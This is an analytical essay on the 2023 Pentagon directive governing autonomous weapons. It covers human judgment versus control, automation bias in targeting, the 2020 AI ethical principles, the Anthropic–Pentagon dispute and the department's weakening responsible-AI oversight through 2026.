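Human Rights Watch also objects that the 2023 text removed references to control. The 2012 directive called for weapons robust enough to minimize failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version drops everything after "failures". An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners that the deletion was for technical accuracy and that people had asked how "control" differed from judgment.

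This deletion changes little. The old phrase was about hijacking, and the 2023 directive still requires protection against tampering and unauthorized interference. Designers of the bomber-hunting aircraft would still have to guard against an enemy hacking it. The change from "human operator" to "operator" matters even less, since an operator must still be a person.

A less conspicuous change, to the definition of "unintended engagement", is more worrying. In 2012 the term meant a use of force that damaged people or objects that operators had not intended to target. In 2023 it became a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators had not intended to target. If the AI missile hits the right bomber and the wreckage falls on a village, that would probably be an unintended engagement under the old definition but probably not under the new one. The official said the aim was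 to broaden the term, which is hard to reconcile with the new wording. The law of war still protects the villagers, and the senior review still considers risks to non-targets, but many of the directive's testing requirements refer to unintended engagements.

The department also gave up some physical control when it widened the exemptions for defensive weapons. Scharre points out that autonomous weapons used to be exempt only if people were located with them and could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. A Phalanx on an uncrewed vessel would have no one aboard to do that.

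### How many targets one decision can cover

Even a well-informed commander has limited foresight. This matters little for the Phalanx, which engages missiles already on their way, or for a missile that flies briefly and hits one target. It matters more for the aircraft, which may attack several bombers over a long mission, and most for a tank that spends days moving through towns. The directive's limits on time and area depend on what the commander intends, with no fixed maximum for either, so a commander with very broad intentions could authorize a great many attacks.

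In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey argues that jamming and the pace of fighting in Ukraine have made it impossible to rely mainly on a person approving each attack. He proposes that commanders instead choose a weapon's program, which sets the targets it may attack and the rules it follows. They would also divide the map into cells, rate the risk in each and set how much autonomy a weapon may use there and for how long. The weapon would store these limits and enforce them using an onboard clock and inertial navigation, so it would not need a data link. When its time ran out, it would switch to its most restrictive mode.

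Carey's proposal would suit the bomber-hunting aircraft, which could have full autonomy over an empty stretch of sea and much less near an air route. It would help the tank less, since civilians can move into a "safe" cell after a commander has approved it. Carey accepts that the main difficulty is keeping the map accurate. His proposal would still be an improvement, because it would record who judged each place safe and when.

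The commander may not deserve all the blame when something goes wrong. DiNapoli describes a drone sent to attack a man in a blue hat. If it kills the wrong man because several men are wearing blue hats, the fault lies mainly with the people who gave the order. If it confuses blue with yellow, the designers and testers may be responsible. Horowitz is right that the commander of the aircraft is accountable, but he leaves out the people who told the commander that the aircraft could recognize bombers.

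### Deferring to the machine

A person who approves every target may simply agree with the computer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. She thinks that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security and that direct human control can make things worse. Navy F/A-18 pilots, for instance, keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches because the flight computer is more reliable.

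In the war in Gaza, Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets, and operators often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorizing a strike, according to the Lieber Institute article by Mako and Al-Thani. The reported error rate was 10 percent. People approved these strikes, so a rule requiring only a human in the loop would not have helped. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing raised a similar worry about speed.

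Three of Horowitz's weapons avoid this kind of rubber-stamping because nobody reviews their targets one by one. The tank might not avoid it if its overseer had to approve a constant stream of proposed shots. Automation bias can also affect decisions made before launch. A commander who sends aircraft after bombers needs to know where the bombers are, and that information may come from AI.

Horowitz told Schneider that he worries more about senior leaders trusting tools like the Maven Smart System too much than about rogue drone swarms. He said the training and procedures that apply to troops don't necessarily apply to those leaders. This is a problem for his reading of the directive, because that reading relies heavily on a commander's informed decision.

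### Meaningful human control

In Geneva in March 2026, over 70 states supported a stricter, binding rule that would require "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate the rest. It prefers the word "control" because it covers both the judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The difference between judgment and control would matter if a ceasefire began while Horowitz's aircraft was out of contact. Its commander could decide that the attacks should stop but would have no way to stop them.

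DiNapoli compares four definitions of the standard, which differ in strictness. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, called in 2014 for full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly. The AI missile fails that test because nobody can recall it. The Phalanx probably fails too, because in automatic mode nobody has time to deliberate about each target. Definitions from the advocacy group Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross also require some ability to intervene.

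The remaining definition, which Horowitz wrote with Scharre in 2015, does not. They asked for informed, conscious decisions by operators who know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to act lawfully. They also asked for design, testing and training that ensure effective control. The missile and the aircraft could both meet this definition. Horowitz now rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", but the 2015 definition is very close to what he calls appropriate human judgment.

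DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt the phrase "meaningful human control" on similarly flexible terms. He argues that control is generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape a system's outcomes, whether by designing and testing, operating or supervising it. Less control at one stage requires more at another. He would also apply the standard to software that develops and proposes targets, an advantage over the directive. DiNapoli cites Jovana Davidovic's 2022 article in *War on the Rocks* as an example of scholars equating meaningful human control with a human in the loop, but his definition shows that the two can be quite different.

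The United States gives several reasons for rejecting the phrase. Horowitz says it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet. US diplomats argue that the law of war already requires human judgment, that no single threshold suits every weapon, and that fixed rules would put US forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them. They also think that focusing on controlling machines can obscure commanders' responsibility. In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

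Horowitz's reason is a good objection to a definition that requires the power to abort, but not to the definition he helped write. The argument about enemies is weaker because, as DiNapoli says in reply to a similar claim, it could be used against any restraint in war. "Good faith" could also be a low standard, because a commander can be honest and still badly informed about what a weapon will do.

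### Anthropic and OpenAI

The standard also bears on the dispute over the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of Anthropic's models. The Congressional Research Service reports that Trump ordered agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in March, but an appeals court ruled against the company in April, which the service says undid the injunction.

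Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but objected that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon resisted extra restrictions in the contract and worried that the company might try to limit the military's use of its models. Reliability also matters to the human judgment standard, because a commander can't make an informed decision to launch a weapon if nobody can predict what it will do.

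According to the Lieber Institute, OpenAI reached an agreement that referred to existing policy requirements for human control. The agreement may be weaker than it seems, because the directive requires human judgment, which the US government has for years refused to call control. If the agreement relies on the directive, it could permit a weapon like Horowitz's AI missile, and a new version of the directive could loosen the requirement further.

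Horowitz's *War on the Rocks* article came out nine months before the dispute, but he discussed the dispute in his interview with Schneider. He called Anthropic's position "very reasonable" and agreed that large language models are not ready to power autonomous weapons. He also thought the fight was needless, because as far as he knew the Pentagon had not been asking for such weapons. He complained that nobody knows what Anthropic means by "fully autonomous weapons".

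He was also sympathetic to a distinction between AI that runs in the cloud and AI on the weapon itself. Autonomous weapons generally operate without a data link, he argued, so a model that runs only in the cloud almost by definition can't power one. This fairly describes a missile in jammed airspace, but the argument does not follow from the directive's definition. A weapon with a working link could attack targets selected by a cloud model, which raises the same problem as other targeting software.

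## Applying the 2020 AI ethical principles

A weapon can allow enough human judgment and still violate the directive's rule on AI. Paragraph 1.2.f, which the Department of Defense added in 2023, requires the AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the five AI ethical principles, from design through use. The secretary of defense issued the principles in a memorandum on 21 February 2020, and they cover all the department's AI, including its business software.

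The 2020 principles do not cover autonomy that works without AI. The 2023 directive's glossary does not define AI, so it is unclear whether the older software in a gun like the Phalanx counts. The missile in Horowitz's example clearly uses AI, because it identifies aircraft with a computer vision algorithm.

### The five principles and the 2019 draft

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, drafted the principles. The board worked on them for 15 months, collected almost 200 pages of public comments and tried out its ideas in a classified session. The Department of Defense announced its final version in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, with several changes from the October 2019 draft in the board's *AI Principles*.

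| Principle | What the adopted text asks | How the draft differed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | People were also responsible for "outcomes"; no mention of care |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Steps to "avoid" bias that would inadvertently harm people |
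| Traceable | Relevant personnel understand the technology and how it works, with data sources, methods and documentation open to audit | Only technical experts had to understand it |
| Reliable | AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and tests cover its safety, security and effectiveness in them throughout its life | "Robustness" instead of effectiveness |
| Governable | AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and someone or something can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways | "Human or automated" disengagement; specific mention of escalatory behavior |

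The department made the language firmer by changing "should" to "will", but it also dropped the word "outcomes". Horowitz says a commander remains accountable for what an autonomous weapon does. The draft nearly put that in writing, but the adopted principle makes people responsible only for developing, deploying and using the AI. The change to "traceable" is an improvement, because a pilot who fires an AI missile needs to understand it too.

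Critics found the principles vague. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told the Associated Press (*Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, 2020) that she worried they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and that the word "appropriate" was open to many interpretations. The directive's human judgment standard also depends on the word "appropriate".

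To make the principles more exact, the 2023 directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements". It also requires combatant commanders to follow the principles when using a weapon. Paragraph 1.2.f is separate from the senior review, so the principles still apply to weapons that are exempt from the review and to those for which it is waived in wartime.

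### Applying them to the AI missile

The "responsible" principle requires judgment and care from the commander who authorizes the missile's use and from everyone who works on it, including the engineers who choose its training images and the officials who accept its test results.

The "equitable" principle, which concerns unintended bias, can apply even to a missile. Suppose its developers trained it on thousands of pictures of enemy bombers and only a few of an ally's transport planes. It might then mistake the ally's planes for bombers much more often than it does American planes. An average accuracy figure could hide this bias, so the developers would need to measure the missile's errors separately for each type of aircraft it might encounter.

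To make the missile traceable, the developers would have to record where the training images came from, how they tested the algorithm and what tends to fool it. This may be difficult if a contractor treats the algorithm as a trade secret. In response to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) survey, the Air Force complained that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO's audit by the news site Bot Mutiny.

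The "reliable" principle requires the developers to define what the missile is for. If they define that use as attacking bombers over open sea, a commander who fires it near a busy air route is using it outside the conditions they tested. The developers also need to keep testing the missile, since the enemy can repaint its bombers or build better decoys.

### Governable, but impossible to recall

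The missile is hardest to reconcile with the "governable" principle. The principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, and nobody can do either to this missile in flight. If the principle required that a human be able to shut the system off at every moment, it would rule out the missile.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the directive, which requires only operator-supervised weapons to let an operator stop an engagement. If "governable" required this of all AI weapons, every autonomous weapon with AI would have to be operator-supervised. The directive also allows a weapon that can't stay within its commander's limits to end the engagement by itself. The board's draft explicitly accepted automated disengagement. The department cut those words, but the adopted text does not require a person to disengage the weapon.

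The missile can therefore probably comply if it can stop itself. Its designers could give it a timer, a boundary it must not cross, and an instruction to crash into the sea if it cannot identify a target with enough confidence. These measures would help if the missile strayed or could not identify a target, but not if its seeker misidentified an airliner as a bomber with high confidence. To catch that error, the designers would need a check that doesn't rely on the same algorithm, such as a receiver for the transponder signals that airliners broadcast. An enemy could imitate those signals to protect its bombers, so the check would sometimes prevent the missile from attacking a legitimate target.

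People can still exercise some control before launch and between launches. The directive, like its 2012 version, requires clear procedures for turning functions off, so a pilot might be able to disable the autonomous search and instead fire at one chosen aircraft. After one missile hits the wrong plane, the department could withdraw the others until engineers fix the software. Withdrawing them would satisfy the principle if "deployed systems" means a type of missile, but it would not protect the people in the first plane.

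The directive does not specify which of these measures is enough. Reviewers who approve such a missile should at least record what would make it stop and which errors that safeguard would miss.

### Kamminga's argument that speed wins

Kamminga (2022), in *More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile*, doubted that the principles would restrain anyone. The Pentagon had adopted Silicon Valley's habits of fast prototyping and constant software updates, and its leaders justified these habits by the need to beat China. The principles came with no authority to enforce them. He argued that as long as countries thought only about military competition, AI ethics would be like bicycle brakes on a hypersonic missile, an image he adapted from the sociologist Ulrich Beck.

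He thought the principles could still play four roles:

- They could fill a gap until binding rules arrived, although he saw no political or bureaucratic will to write any.
- They could take the place of regulation. Even then, a public promise might force the department to report on its progress and explain any failure to keep it.
- They could push contractors to make their AI trustworthy and explainable.
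- They could encourage other countries to adopt similar principles, as NATO and the United Kingdom had already done.

He wanted more resources for responsible AI, more shared research with allies and with countries outside NATO, and a long-term strategy that treated ethics as a core national value and a source of soft power. He also wanted developers to build the principles into AI from the start, and humans to set the limits on its military use. None of these measures would create the enforcement authority he said was missing, and he doubted that legislation or regulation would solve the problem either.

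Four months later, the 2023 directive added some enforcement. When an AI weapon needs senior review, the reviewers can now reject it for not following the principles. This is weaker than oversight by an independent regulator, because the reviewers belong to the department that wants the weapon and they don't review exempt weapons. It is still more enforcement than Kamminga expected, at least for weapons.

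### Had the department said nothing about implementation?

Kamminga also wrote, incorrectly, that there had been no public statements on implementing the principles. Deputy Secretary Hicks had signed a memorandum on their implementation on 26 May 2021, and the department's news service publicized it. The memorandum set out six tenets: governance, warfighter trust, the AI product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements, a wider "ecosystem" of partners, and the workforce (Department of Defense, 2021). It also created a Responsible AI Working Council and gave it 150 days to finish a detailed plan.

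That plan was the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divided the work into 64 lines of effort. Hicks signed it in June 2022, about eight months after the deadline but three months before Kamminga's article.

He was more accurate about results. In March 2022, CNAS's *Putting Principles into Practice*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, had described the application of responsible AI as "still at a nascent stage." By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the GAO audit.

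Among efforts to apply the principles, Kamminga thought most highly of the guidelines that the Defense Innovation Unit published in November 2021. The unit is a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, and it is separate from the board that drafted the principles. Because the guidelines were public, his praise contradicted his own claim about public statements. The guidelines apply the principles throughout a technology's life and require a check that each prototype or project follows them. Kamminga thought it unclear whether they could reconcile speed with care.

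Merel Ekelhof, who worked on policy in the department's AI office, disagreed that the two were in conflict. In the Lieber Institute's *Translating AI Ethical Principles into Practice*, she argued that people adopt AI faster when they have good reason to trust it. She also warned that no single review or test could ensure responsible AI, because everyone from engineers to commanders has a part in it. Her claim about trust is plausible, particularly for pilots who have to fly near AI-controlled aircraft, but she gave no example of a program that moved faster because of the principles.

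### The 2016 exchange

*War on the Rocks* had published an earlier version of this dispute in August 2016. *My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics*, by Joseph Brecher, Heath Niemi and Andrew Hill, warned that "self-imposed and self-important" legal and ethical limits could put US forces at a decisive disadvantage. Brecher was a retired Army colonel, Niemi was a serving Army colonel, and Hill was a professor at the Army War College.

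They presented the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Neither the United States nor its rivals want to lose control of their weapons, so both would prefer to keep humans in charge. But a side that does so may face an enemy whose weapons decide faster and keep working when their data links fail. Each side therefore builds autonomous weapons in case the other does. They added that authoritarian rivals care about the ethics of these weapons only when doing so gives them an advantage, and that states drop inconvenient treaties in wartime, as the United States and Germany did with limits on submarine warfare. They wanted the United States to build the weapons first and then use its lead to influence what other states do.

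The speed and jamming arguments are good, and Horowitz still makes the second. The game theory is weaker. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building the weapons whatever the other does, so knowing more about the other side doesn't help. The authors nonetheless expect better information to encourage cooperation. That makes more sense in what game theorists call a stag hunt, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. But in that case the United States might be able to rely on inspections instead of building the weapons first, although inspectors can count missile silos much more easily than they can tell whether a drone's software needs a human's approval.

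Some War on the Rocks commentary also contained factual errors. It cited the Ottawa Treaty as an American mistake on mines and cluster munitions, but the United States never joined the treaty, which does not cover cluster munitions. It also predicted battalions of autonomous Russian robots in 2018, but none appeared.

Six days later, Schieman (2016), an Army strategic plans officer, replied in *Killer Robots* that the real obstacles were an acquisition system too slow for the technology and a shortage of ideas about how to use it, not ethics. He argued that an army that treats force as a matter of power alone can no longer explain how it differs from a criminal gang. He also doubted that fully autonomous weapons would soon have a clear advantage, since enemies could hack or jam them and commanders would struggle to make the weapons follow their intent.

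Both articles cite the 2012 directive. Brecher and colleagues believed the directive restricted fully autonomous weapons to non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and they asked the Pentagon to update it. Schieman pointed out that they had overlooked the procedure for approving lethal weapons. He was right about the text, which undermines much of their complaint.

### What causes the delay?

Horowitz blames false beliefs about the rules, and the 2016 article is good evidence for his view, because it quotes the directive but wrongly presents a list of exempt uses as a limit. The Associated Press made a different mistake in 2020, when it reported that the 2012 directive required humans to be in control of automated weapons.

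Schieman corrected the first mistake within a week, in the same magazine, but Horowitz was still arguing against similar beliefs nine years later. Correcting people in print evidently doesn't work very well. Even if every official understood the directive, the slow acquisition system Schieman describes would remain.

Kamminga thought ethics was too weak to slow the military down, which is almost the opposite of Brecher and colleagues' complaint that ethical limits could lead to defeat in a war. Both could be right in principle, because they were writing about different rules. But none of these writers names a weapon that ethical limits delayed, and Kamminga does not name one that went ahead in breach of the principles. Schieman's explanation needs the fewest assumptions, since slow procurement can delay a weapon whatever anyone believes about the directive.

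### Do the principles still apply?

The 2020 AI ethical principles apply to weapons because the 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 restates all five and remains in force. The update that Trump ordered in June 2026 could remove them.

The department's leaders have become openly hostile to some of the ideas behind the 2020 principles. In an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." A section on "Responsible AI" calls for models without ideological "tuning" and without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. The strategy neither names nor cancels the five principles, but it orders the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new approach.

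Hegseth went further in a speech that month. "Gone are the days of equitable AI", he said, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, and he associated the term with diversity programs and social justice. The adopted principle covers unintended bias, such as a missile's tendency to mistake an ally's transport plane for a bomber. A speech cannot amend the directive, but it might discourage a program manager from funding tests for such errors.

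Defense One (2026) interpreted the strategy as treating responsible AI and ethics as "blockers" to eliminate. The strategy's list of blockers does not mention ethics, but it includes testing and certification, on which the "reliable" principle depends. The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set in statute. Read literally, that power covers both the directive and the principles. The directive, however, gives the deputy secretary the power to waive senior review and provides no waiver for the principles. The strategy does not specify which rule would prevail.

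In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* still treated the principles as policy and responsible AI as the department's way of carrying them out. On its web page *Responsible AI*, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) promises that the department does not develop or deploy AI that is inconsistent with the principles.

GAO's survey of ten AI projects gives some reason to doubt that promise. Officials on four said their requirements were not aligned with the six tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and a sample of ten cannot represent the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February.

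Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the document containing the principles was "a memo" and "not a department instruction". That is a fair description for most AI projects, but weapons teams can't treat the principles as optional, because DoD Directive 3000.09 also requires consistency with the 2022 Pathway, which is organized around them.

The offices that implement the principles also still exist, but they are weaker. Until August 2025, the AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also approves autonomous weapons before formal development and sets up the Barrier Removal Board. The same official therefore supervises the people who interpret the principles, judges whether a weapon's plans comply with them, and must remove obstacles to speed.

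The AI office's Responsible AI Division is short of staff and unlikely to fill its vacancies, which may include the post of AI ethicist. The working council that Hicks created did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that gap, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their share of the 2022 plan. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter that defines its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. The department agreed to write a charter and address the staffing problem but had done neither as of 22 October 2026.
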